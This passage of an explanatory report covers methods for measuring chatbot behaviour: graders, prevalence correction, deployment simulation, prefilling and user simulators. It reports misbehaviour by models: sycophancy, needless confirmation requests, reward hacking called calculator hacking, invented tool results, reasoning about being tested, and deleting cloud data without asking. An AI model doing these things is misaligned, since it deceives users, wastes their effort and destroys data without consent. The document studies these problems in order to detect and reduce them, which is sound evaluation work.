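The audit did not test this attack, so it cannot settle the disagreement. But the experiment understates how much random sampling hinders an attacker, because it always included the target's conversation. In a real study, an attacker could plant more conversations but could not make Clio select the target's.

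Better privacy also makes the tool less useful for finding faults. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially. Each outside group received a sample of 250,000 conversations, in which a minimum of 50 already hides any pattern rarer than 1 in 5,000. At 1.2 billion conversations a week, a pattern just below that threshold would occur almost 240,000 times. Clio's developers warn that it cannot find rare behaviour or prove that a behaviour is absent.

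### From groups to counts

Clio's groups are also a poor basis for measuring how common a problem is. Two runs on the same data produce different groups, so a group may grow or shrink when nothing has changed. The groups' descriptions also tend to be too negative. In its guidance to the outside researchers, Anthropic warns that a model asked to find a fault in every conversation will find one, and that it may describe simple agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic adds that Clio's published accuracy figures apply only to topics, not to judgements about how the chatbot behaved or how the user felt. It recommends measuring prevalence with a grader that chooses from fixed categories.

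Chatterji and colleagues used graders of this kind to study ChatGPT. They sampled about 1.1 million conversations and chose one user message from each. Software removed identifying details, then a model classified the message, using up to ten earlier messages as context. No one on the research team read any of these messages. To check the graders, OpenAI's annotators labelled 149 messages from WildChat, the public collection of chats.

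The researchers measured agreement with *Cohen's kappa* (κ), which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people each label half of the messages as work-related. They would agree on 50% by chance, so if they agree on 90%, κ is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

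| Question | κ between two people | κ between the grader and most people |
|---|---|---|
| Is the message about work? | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Is the user asking, doing or expressing? | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| What is the topic? | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Was the user satisfied? | 0.20 | 0.14 |

The first three graders agreed with the annotators' majority label more closely than the annotators agreed with one another. This comparison somewhat favors the graders, because a majority vote removes some of the annotators' individual mistakes. Even so, the graders seem good enough to describe what people use ChatGPT for.

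The last row matters most to a team judging a new version, and the grader did little better than chance on it. The annotators hardly agreed with one another either. They saw the user's messages but not ChatGPT's reply, and a user's next message often gives little sign of satisfaction. In a separate check, Chatterji and colleagues compared the grader's classifications with about 60,000 thumbs ratings. After a thumbs down, the grader was about equally likely to classify the interaction as good or bad. It was much better at recognising satisfied users than the dissatisfied ones a team most needs to find.

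Even when software can read the replies, it often disagrees with people about which is better. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 choose the better reply in about 55,000 comparisons that people had already judged. The model agreed with the human choice 68% of the time. Some of the disagreement comes from noise in the human choices, but a grader that differs from people in nearly a third of cases could easily misjudge a small improvement.

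### When most flags are false

Even a much better grader can give a misleading count if the behaviour is rare. A grader's *sensitivity* is the share of real cases that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of clean conversations that it correctly leaves unflagged. Suppose a fault occurs in 0.1% of conversations, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. In a million conversations:

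| | Conversations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| With the fault | 1,000 | 900 |
| Without the fault | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,890 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flags, about 8%, are correct. A team that took the flag rate as the prevalence would report 1.09%, almost eleven times the true figure.

The grader would still be useful for finding examples. A reviewer who read 500 flagged conversations would see about 41 real cases, whereas 500 random conversations would probably contain one or none.

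The team can also correct the count if it knows the grader's error rates. The flag rate is the sum of the real cases that the grader catches and the clean ones that it flags by mistake:

flag rate = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the prevalence *p* gives

*p* = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.001, the correct answer.

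For rare faults, however, the correction depends heavily on the specificity. If the true specificity were 98.9% and the team used 99%, it would estimate a prevalence of 0.21%, more than twice the true value. If the true specificity were 99.1%, the estimate would be negative. To know the specificity to within 0.1 points, people would have to check the grader on about 38,000 clean conversations, which would take one reviewer a year and a half at 500 a week.

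Comparing two versions avoids much of this difficulty, provided the grader has the same error rates on both. The false alarms then cancel, and the difference between the flag rates is the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), or 0.89 in this example. But the new version may write in a style that the grader judges less accurately. If the grader wrongly flagged 1.1% of clean replies from the new version instead of 1%, the fault would seem to have doubled even if its true rate had not changed.

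### Combining a few human labels with many machine labels

For more common behaviours, a team can correct the grader without estimating its sensitivity and specificity separately. *Prediction-powered inference* combines a small set of human labels with a much larger set of machine labels. As *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) explains, the automatic system can be biased as long as it is reasonably accurate. In its simplest form:

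estimate = average machine label in the large sample + average of (human label − machine label) in the small sample

Suppose a grader finds a behaviour in 28% of 100,000 conversations. People then read 500 other conversations, which the grader also labels. The people find the behaviour in 25% of these and the grader finds it in 27%, which is 2 points too high. Subtracting those 2 points from the original 28% gives a corrected estimate of 26%.

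Adding the grader makes the estimate more precise. The human labels alone would have a standard error of 1.9 points. If the grader disagrees with people on 6% of the conversations, the combined estimate has a standard error of 1.1 points. Without the grader, people would have to label about 1,550 conversations to match that precision.

A refined version multiplies the machine labels by a number λ (lambda) in both parts of the formula. When λ is 0, the estimate uses only the human labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and that with a suitable λ it is at least as precise as the human labels alone. Choosing λ well takes data, though, and *Regression for the Mean* (2024) found that with very few human labels, prediction-powered inference sometimes did worse than those labels alone.

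The method also does little to improve the count of a rare fault. With the 0.1% prevalence and the error rates of the earlier example, even the best λ would reduce the variance by only about 7%, because so few of the flagged conversations contain the fault.

The human labels also have to come from the same population as the machine labels. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work in this area also assumes that researchers choose what to label without regard to earlier answers, although newer versions relax this assumption. Even the first requirement is difficult to meet for a private chat log, because people must read a random sample of the conversations, and privacy rules may let them read only public chats or those that users have submitted as feedback. The mathematical guarantee then applies only to those conversations, not to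 the whole log.

### Sycophancy in personal guidance

In Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), an automated count of conversations led to a change in training. The researchers sampled 1 million Claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000, each from a different user. A grader then picked out those in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job, and excluded requests for facts. This left 37,657 conversations, about 6%. The most common subjects were health (27%), careers (26%), relationships (12%) and personal finance (11%).

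Another grader checked for sycophancy, based on whether Claude was willing to push back, kept to its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. Claude would fail, for example, if it agreed that someone's partner was "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing one side of the story. The grader found sycophancy in 9% of all guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

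The overall rate of 9% did not show these differences. Conversations about relationships made up about 12% of the total, and 25% of them were sycophantic, so they contributed 0.12 × 25 = 3 of the 9 percentage points, or a third of all sycophantic conversations. The rate across all other subjects combined was under 7%.

Reviewers checking general quality would hardly have noticed the problem, because a random sample of 1,000 of the 639,000 conversations would contain about two with sycophantic relationship advice.

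These percentages are the grader's flag rates, and the true rates could differ because the grader makes mistakes. If its sensitivity were 90% and its specificity 95%, the correction formula would reduce the overall rate from 9% to 4.7%, but the relationship rate only from 25% to 23.5%. False alarms distort a rate most where the behaviour is uncommon, so the contrast between subjects would be sharper than the published figures suggest. If the specificity were 91%, all the flags behind the overall 9% could be false, but most of those behind the 25% would still be correct unless the grader was much less accurate on relationships.

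Anthropic chose to work on relationships instead of spirituality because relationships had the largest number of sycophantic conversations. The researchers looked for a cause and found that users challenged Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% elsewhere. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with such pushback and 9% of those without. If pushback had the same effect on every subject, six more challenges per hundred conversations would raise the sycophancy rate by about half a point, a small part of the 16-point gap between relationship conversations and the average. Pushback may have a stronger effect in relationship conversations, or the larger problem may be that Claude hears only one side of a quarrel.

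The researchers identified the ways users pushed back, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail, and created fictional relationship conversations around them. During training, Claude wrote two replies to each, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's published principles for the model. The team then tested the new models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, a technique called prefilling. In relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. It also improved on other subjects, as did another new model, Claude Mythos Preview.

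Much else had changed between the models, and Anthropic says it cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data. The evaluation also relied on Claude at almost every stage. One copy of Claude graded the training replies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 measured sycophancy. If both missed the same kind of flattery, training could leave it in place and the test would miss it too. People checked only a small part of the grading, using conversations that users had submitted as feedback.

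### Criteria that change during grading

Checking a grader against people assumes that the people know what they are looking for. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, found that people often work this out while grading. The researchers built a tool that suggests criteria for judging a model's output and writes several automatic checks for each. The user marks some outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that agree best with those marks. Nine professionals who build products with language models tried it on a simple task, in which a model had to pick out well-known names from tweets.

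Participants needed criteria to grade, but grading led them to change those criteria, which Shankar and colleagues called *criteria drift*. Sometimes people added a criterion after seeing a new kind of failure, and sometimes they reinterpreted an existing one. Two participants first rejected any answer that included anything other than proper nouns, then decided to accept answers in which most items were proper nouns. One participant twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier marks, and another said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

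Written criteria can also hide disagreement. All the participants wanted no hashtags in the answers, but one meant that the model should ignore "#Nike" altogether, while another wanted it to list "Nike" without the symbol. The tool gave both participants the same check for the symbol, which satisfied only the second.

This study was small, covered a narrow task and gave each person at most 40 minutes, so it cannot show how common criteria drift is. But "sycophantic" is a much vaguer criterion than "proper noun", so there is little reason to expect less drift when people judge a chatbot's advice.

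Drift makes it hard to compare versions. If a team revises its definition of sycophancy between two releases, it has to grade the old version again under the new definition. The machine grading is easy to repeat, but people also have to redo the labels used to check it. The participants who relaxed "all" to "most" did so after seeing what the model usually produced. A team that loosens its standards this way can also record an improvement without improving the model.

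When nobody may read the conversations, people have fewer chances to notice that a criterion is wrong. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) explains that the company's staff revise their questions many times over several weeks. The outside research groups could not do this, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. They tested their questions on WildChat instead, where they could compare the answers with the conversations. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that had worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's data. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had misled the model. The descriptions themselves raised that suspicion, but a badly worded question that produced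 plausible descriptions would have been much harder to catch.

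## Can a new model be tried on past conversations before release?

Before releasing a new model, a team can have it answer real messages from the log of past conversations. This helps predict how the new model will behave, whereas sampling and grading the log can only show how the current one does. OpenAI calls this method *deployment simulation* and now reports the resulting forecasts in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models.

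### How a replay works

Suppose a user told ChatGPT about a prescribed medicine last month, discussed its side effects for a few messages and then asked whether she could stop taking it. The conversation up to and including that question is a *prefix*. The team deletes the old model's answer and everything after it, gives the prefix to the unreleased model and collects a new answer. Williams and colleagues do this in five steps:

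1. They draw a simple random sample of user messages from recent conversations and keep the prefix that ends with each one.
2. The new model writes the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the live product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers write a grader for every fault on their list, including any new ones, and freeze its instructions. The share of replies that it flags is their forecast for live use.
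5. After the release, they run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

The last step makes the method unusual, because a forecast of 37 harassing replies per 100,000 can be checked against live use and found to be badly wrong. An ordinary offline score is hard to prove wrong because it does not correspond to any quantity in live use.

But the check only compares flag rates from the same graders before and after release, so it doesn't test whether the flags are correct. Most of the faults that Williams and colleagues tracked occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 replies. At such low rates, many of the flags could be false, and the forecast would still look accurate if the graders made the same mistakes both times.

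### The test on four releases

Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations were with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they reply. The researchers checked a set of forecasts for each model after the first. Their graders looked for 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed or unsafe content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as inventing the results of a tool.

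The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered in advance what they would measure and how they would score it. They filed a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed a second set on 20 April, when people had been using GPT-5.4 for more than a month. The main results come from this second set, which the researchers filed a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcome.

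The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler ways of forecasting. One was OpenAI's existing test, which covers nine of the content faults and uses hard prompts, meaning real messages that had led earlier models to misbehave. The other was to assume that the new model would misbehave at the same rate as the last one.

### More common or less common?

A team may first want to know only whether a fault will become more or less common. Among the faults the hard prompts cover, the real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the hard prompts did so in 7.

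Part of that gap comes from the three extremism cases. No model produced extremist content on any of the hard prompts, so they could not show whether it would rise or fall, and Williams and colleagues counted these cases as misses. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the hard prompts seven times. For changes smaller than a factor of 1.5, neither method did much better than chance. The simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and the hard prompts in 9.

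Among the larger changes, the simulation got the direction wrong once. It predicted that disallowed sexual content would fall with GPT-5.2, from 56 to 38 replies per 100,000, but the real rate rose from 53 to 89, which made such content the most common of the nine faults in that model.

### How common will each fault be?

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the real rates. On a logarithmic scale, the 60 forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates. That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some faults are a hundred times as common as others and tend to stay that way. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the real rates have a correlation of about 0.88 with the forecasts and about 0.87 with GPT-5.2's old rates.

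The registered test scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed count:

score = −[*K* log *q* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *q*)] / *N*

where *q* is the forecast rate, *N* is the number of replies sampled after release and *K* is the number flagged. Lower scores are better. The simulation scored better than the assumption of no change in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average. The *p*-value was 0.66, which gives no support to the claim that the simulation was more accurate.

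A few common faults dominate this average. The forecast rate for fabricated facts was 127 per 100,000, but the old rate was 268 and the new rate turned out to be 322. Without that category, the simulation would have come out ahead. The researchers first entered the old rate as 74, a copying error that favoured their own method, and corrected it after seeing the results.

The simulation scored better than the hard prompts in 6 of 9 categories, with a *p*-value of 0.047. The researchers do not treat this as confirmation because this comparison, too, includes a correction they made after seeing the outcome. The forecasts they had filed before the release were not significantly better than either alternative.

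Williams and colleagues note that the simulation did better on the faults that changed most. It beat the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. However, an assumption of no change is bound to do badly on faults selected because they changed, and a team preparing a release cannot know which faults those will be. It has only the forecast. In eight categories, the forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by at least a factor of 1.5:

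| Behaviour (per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Reasoning that it is in a test | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Claiming physical experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
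| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first five moved in the forecast direction, some of them by almost exactly the forecast amount. The last three moved the other way.

Harassment shows one reason for such errors. The simulated rate for GPT-5.2 was 37.6, a third below that model's real rate, so the simulation was missing many cases. The simulated rate for GPT-5.4 was almost the same, at 36.5. Comparing the two simulated rates would have given a prediction much closer to the real increase of 13% than the large fall in the table.

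### Calculator hacking

The worst miss involved a fault that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues call this *calculator hacking*. It is a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to score highly in training without doing what its developers intended.

The method's main success was finding calculator hacking when the researchers simulated GPT-5.1's release in retrospect. This is the only new kind of misalignment they know of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied, and the automated audit could have alerted OpenAI to it before users noticed. But this is a single case, and the behaviour was fairly common.

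For GPT-5.4, the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A team relying on the forecast would have expected the problem almost to disappear, when in fact it tripled. To find out why, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own users' messages, which they could do only after the release. This lets them split the error into two factors:

forecast / real rate = (forecast / rate on own prefixes) × (rate on own prefixes / real rate)

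The first factor is the *prefix error*, which arises because the forecast used conversations with GPT-5.2, and people may talk to GPT-5.4 differently. The second is the *environment error*, which arises because the simulation does not run the model exactly as the live product does. The two errors can have opposite signs and partly cancel.

If the environment had been perfect, no category's forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. The environment must therefore account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator-hacking forecast's error. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the live product's, a problem they have since corrected.

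The miss also weakens the case for the audit. The researchers had about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2 to replay. At a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, the replays would contain three or four cases of calculator hacking, well below the ten the researchers require. If calculator hacking had first appeared in GPT-5.4, they might well have overlooked it.

### Forecasts for a real release

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes how the company applied the method to GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026. Sol answered messages from conversations with its predecessor, GPT-5.5. OpenAI measured the environment error before Sol's release by replaying GPT-5.5 on the same messages and comparing the results with GPT-5.5's real rates. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI compared the two models' simulated rates to keep this error from distorting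 the forecast.

OpenAI forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that bad responses on mental health would fall by about 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%. It judged that the increase did not materially change the model's overall risk. OpenAI used a 10% significance level without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some of the apparent changes may be due to chance.

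The result for sexual content was different on the hard prompts, where GPT-5.5 failed 5.6% of the time and Sol 5.2%, a slight improvement. Sol's failure rate on these prompts was also about 75 times its forecast rate in ordinary use. OpenAI warns that error rates on such prompts do not represent average traffic, because it built the test from cases its models were handling badly.

OpenAI had also published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but it never properly checked them because it had since changed the simulation too much to compare them with the real rates. The forecasts therefore lost their main advantage over an ordinary test score, which is that they can be checked against real use.

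### When the model uses tools

Past conversations are relatively easy to replay when the chatbot only writes text, but harder when it also uses outside tools. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may call these tools hundreds of times during one task to read and change files or send requests over a network. By the time of the replay, those files have changed. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

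Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools. To make its responses realistic, they gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only access to some network services. They tested this on tasks drawn from about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees. A further model was then given the real and simulated continuations of each task and had to identify the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% when it had all of them, where 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart.

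But the researchers had tuned the simulator against this judge for eight rounds, and a similar test for GPT-5.6 Sol gave 42%. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that inconsistent tool results can reveal that a task is artificial and change what the model does. Better models will probably detect more of these inconsistencies, so the simulation has to keep improving.

Some evidence suggests that the coding forecasts are useful. In the simulation, Sol did seriously unwanted things, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5 did. When OpenAI monitored its employees' real use of Sol, it found an increase of similar size. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI has since repeated the exercise for GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 internal tasks, and Astra received about half as many high-severity flags as Sol.

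### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers cannot use a company's private log, but they can replay WildChat. The average error with WildChat is a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. That is surprisingly small for data from 2023 and 2024. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) examined WildChat more closely. They had five OpenAI models each write new replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations, and compared the rates of 19 faults with those in live use.

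The public data showed roughly which faults were common and which were rare. About 95% of the estimates were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. On WildChat conversations, GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking at close to its real rate, although those conversations took place long before the model existed.

It is less useful for close comparisons. When Williams and colleagues used it to predict which of two models would do better on a given fault, they were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Errors in the estimates were also about 37 times as large for the six faults most closely tied to longer tasks and tools as for the others. WildChat contains few conversations involving such tasks or tools. In about two thirds of the sample, the user wrote no more than two messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

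OpenAI's graders use a model's private reasoning to judge deception, but outsiders usually cannot see that either. In Sheahan and Carroll's test, hiding the reasoning raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, perhaps because a model's doubts sometimes appear only in its reasoning.

Public conversations also allow the same test on competitors' models. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to flag replies it considered misaligned. Anthropic researchers had also ranked 11 of these models, using a tool that invents conversations, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. This agreement with a competitor's ranking is reassuring because GPT-5.4 may favour OpenAI's models, and the second judge that Sheahan and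 Carroll tried was also from OpenAI. But both tests may mainly measure ordinary faults, such as poor handling of uncertainty, and reveal little about rarer and more serious ones.

An outside group can therefore make its own estimates but cannot check them, because only the developer knows the real rates. The published checks all concern OpenAI's models. WildChat consists of conversations with ChatGPT, so it may represent the users of other chatbots less well.

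### Replaying known failures

A team can also choose conversations because something went wrong in them. Anthropic did this to test how Claude handles conversations about suicide and self-harm. It used prefilling on real conversations that users had shared through the feedback button, and later used the same method for relationship advice. Older versions of Claude had written the earlier replies, sometimes badly, but the new model treats them as its own. Models tend to stay consistent with what they appear to have said, so changing course is harder than answering well from the start.

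Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91% of these conversations and Sonnet 4.5 in 73%, compared with 36% for the older Opus 4.1. The models differed much less on single invented messages that showed a clear risk, where Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 98.6% of the time and Opus 4.1 97.2%.

Anthropic says that the test measures whether a newer model can recover from an older one's mistakes, not how likely it is to respond well from the beginning, so the 91% does not mean that Opus 4.5 fails in 9% of conversations about suicide. A high recovery rate also does not prove that failures have become less common overall. Suppose an old model fails in 1% of conversations, and a new one repairs 91% of those failures but also fails in 1% of the conversations that the old model handled well. The new failure rate is 0.01 × 0.09 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 1.08%, slightly higher than before, but a team that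 replayed only the old failures would see a large improvement.

Chance can also make a repair look more successful than it is. If a model answers a message badly 30% of the time, replaying that message after a failure will produce a good answer 70% of the time, even if the model hasn't changed, so the team has to replay the old model too. The effect is probably smaller in prefilling, because the earlier bad replies stay in the conversation and influence the next one.

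OpenAI's results on factual errors show that a new model can improve much more on the errors users reported than it does overall. OpenAI replayed conversations in which users had reported a false statement, and counted how often each model repeated that statement and how many errors it made in total. GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the reported errors significantly less often than GPT-5.5 but made only slightly fewer errors in total.

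Prefilling results are also hard to interpret if the team doesn't select conversations that went wrong. In Anthropic's test for sycophancy, which used a broad set of older conversations, Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately in only 10%, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Some of those conversations may have contained little to correct. Anthropic attributes Haiku's higher score to training that emphasised pushing back. Its testers sometimes found the pushback excessive, so a higher score on this test may not mean a better chatbot.

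Past conversations chosen for showing a particular fault are the right ones for checking whether it has been fixed, because a random sample would contain too few cases. A random sample is still needed to measure how common the fault is.

### What a replay leaves out

A replay normally stops after one reply. If the new model asks the user why she takes her medicine, she is not there to answer. Williams and colleagues simulated further turns in early experiments but found that this did not meaningfully improve their estimates.

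The split between prefix and environment error provides some reassurance on this point. GPT-5.4's own conversations include its earlier replies and people's reactions to them, yet using GPT-5.2's conversations instead changed no fault's rate by more than a factor of about 2.5. However, the two models were neighbouring versions of the same product, and a model with a very different manner or new tools could lead people to have different conversations. The researchers also collected the GPT-5.4 conversations within three weeks of its release, before habits that take months to form could have appeared.

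The way people use a chatbot can also change while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of the typical fault varied more from week to week under one model than it changed between one model and the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. Anyone who simply compares live rates before and after a release could therefore attribute a difference to the new model when it came from a change in what people were asking. Replaying the same messages to both models avoids this problem. Forecasts from a replay still depend on next month's messages resembling last month's, and the researchers now think they should have used only the most recent conversations.

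The published tests also count faults, which is only part of judging whether a chatbot has improved. OpenAI says the same procedure could forecast any property of a model's replies, but it has not reported whether a replay can predict which of two models people will find more useful.

Replaying past conversations misses rare failures because it covers only a sample. OpenAI does not expect to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Some failures may also depend on abilities that only the new model has, which old messages would not prompt it to use. Developers have to provoke both kinds of failure deliberately to see them before release.

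## What do invented conversations add, and where do they mislead?

Invented conversations let a team see how a model handles situations that are missing from the log or that staff can't look at because of privacy rules. The team can test whether a model will help someone plan a poisoning, or flatter a user who believes she can read her cat's mind, without waiting for such a person to appear. It can also give a model a reason to delete a fictional company's files, which puts no real files at risk. Staff can read every word of these conversations because they involve no real user's privacy.

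The team also controls the conditions, so it can send the same message to the old and new models, or send one model two messages that differ only in the user's age. But someone has to imagine the situation, and a detail no real user would supply can change the result.

### Prompts written by hand

In the simplest method, a person writes the messages and a standard for judging the replies. Anthropic, for example, tested its models on single messages written as if by people at clear risk of suicide. Claude Opus 4.5 and the older Opus 4.1 performed almost equally on these messages but differed widely when they had to continue real conversations, so a team with only the invented messages would have missed the difference.

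Longer conversations are hard to script because the writer has to compose the user's second message without knowing the model's first reply. That reply may be a question about which medicine the user takes, while the scripted second message thanks the model for its advice. *SimulatorArena* (2025) criticises tests with pre-written user messages, such as MT-Bench, for producing unnatural and shallow conversations.

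### A model in the user's role

A *user simulator* is a language model that plays the user. The developer gives it a goal and some facts, and it writes each message in response to the chatbot's last reply.

τ-bench, a test of customer-service chatbots, works this way. In one of its 165 tasks, the simulated customer wants a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The chatbot has to find out what she needs, follow the airline's rules and make the booking in a database. A program then checks whether the database has ended up in the expected state.

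Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, checked the simulators by having 451 people play the customers in the same tasks. The chatbot ran on GPT-5.2 throughout, and the researchers compared the people with 31 simulators. GPT-4o was a fairly typical one:

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o as customer |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
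| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The simulators also tended to give their name, email address and order number all at once, whereas people often waited for the chatbot to ask. When something went wrong, people were more likely to complain, while simulators politely tried something else. These counts come from word lists and pattern matching, so they are approximate.

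Clear and patient customers are easier to serve, and the chatbot did better with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people. It completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and 77.8% with the most favourable simulator. Models also rated the service more highly than people did. GPT-5.1's ratings exceeded people's by 18% of the scale overall, and by 55% of the scale for how human the chatbot seemed.

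The automatic check also has problems. Of the conversations it marked as failures, people considered 70.6% successful. Of those it passed, they considered a third unsuccessful or only partly successful. Customers can misjudge success too, since they don't see the database, but the size of the disagreement suggests that the check and the customers measure different things.

Simulators can also make a chatbot look worse than it is. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, sorted τ-bench's retail tasks by how often GPT-4o completed them in five attempts with a simulated customer, then gave 18 of the tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. With Americans, GPT-4o succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had failed in all five simulated attempts, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had completed in three of the five.

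Chance may explain part of the first result. A task with a true success rate of 20% has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, so some of the "impossible" tasks would probably have gone better on another try with the same simulator. Chance is less likely to explain the second result, because the average success rate across all the retail tasks was 67.8%, and scores on the middling tasks would tend to rise towards that average if the tasks were repeated.

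The measured success rate also depends on which model simulates the customer. With the same chatbot, it was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A team that changed its simulator between releases could therefore record a nine-point improvement even if the chatbot had not changed.

An average over simulated customers can also hide groups that the chatbot serves badly. In the United States, the chatbot succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was almost 19 points, though one group had only 22 participants. The simulator was also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Its success rates differed from the real ones by an average of 20.3 points, compared with 11.7 for Standard American English.

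Both studies used volunteers playing a part in customer-service tasks, which have a fixed goal, but much of what people do with a general chatbot has no fixed goal. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes assistants that were trained on different simulators and then tested with people. It reports the gap is widest on open-ended tasks such as creative writing, where a simulator's drift from realistic behaviour does the most damage.

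### Training a model to behave like a user

One explanation for these differences is that developers trained the simulating model to be a good assistant, and it still behaves like one when it plays the user. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to play the user instead. They had GPT-4o summarise what the user wanted in each of about 344,000 WildChat conversations. The small model learned to use this summary and the conversation so far to write the user's next message or end the conversation.

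The result, UserLM-8b, resembled real users in several ways. Software for detecting machine-written text gave its opening messages an average 80% likelihood of being human-written, compared with 90% for real users' messages and 3% for GPT-4o's. UserLM-8b also stayed in the user's role more reliably than GPT-4o. When the assistant claimed not to know the answer to a multiple-choice question and asked the user for it, UserLM-8b avoided answering 94% of the time, compared with 39% for GPT-4o playing the user.

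Naous and colleagues then used the simulators to test GPT-4o as an assistant on 65 mathematics and programming tasks, with ten conversations for each. It scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. They consider the lower figure more realistic, but they did not have people attempt the same tasks, so nobody knows which figure is closer to the score with real users. UserLM-8b may have caused some of the assistant's failures, because it passed on only about 76% of the information in the task, compared with about 85% for GPT-4o, and often added requirements that were not in the task.

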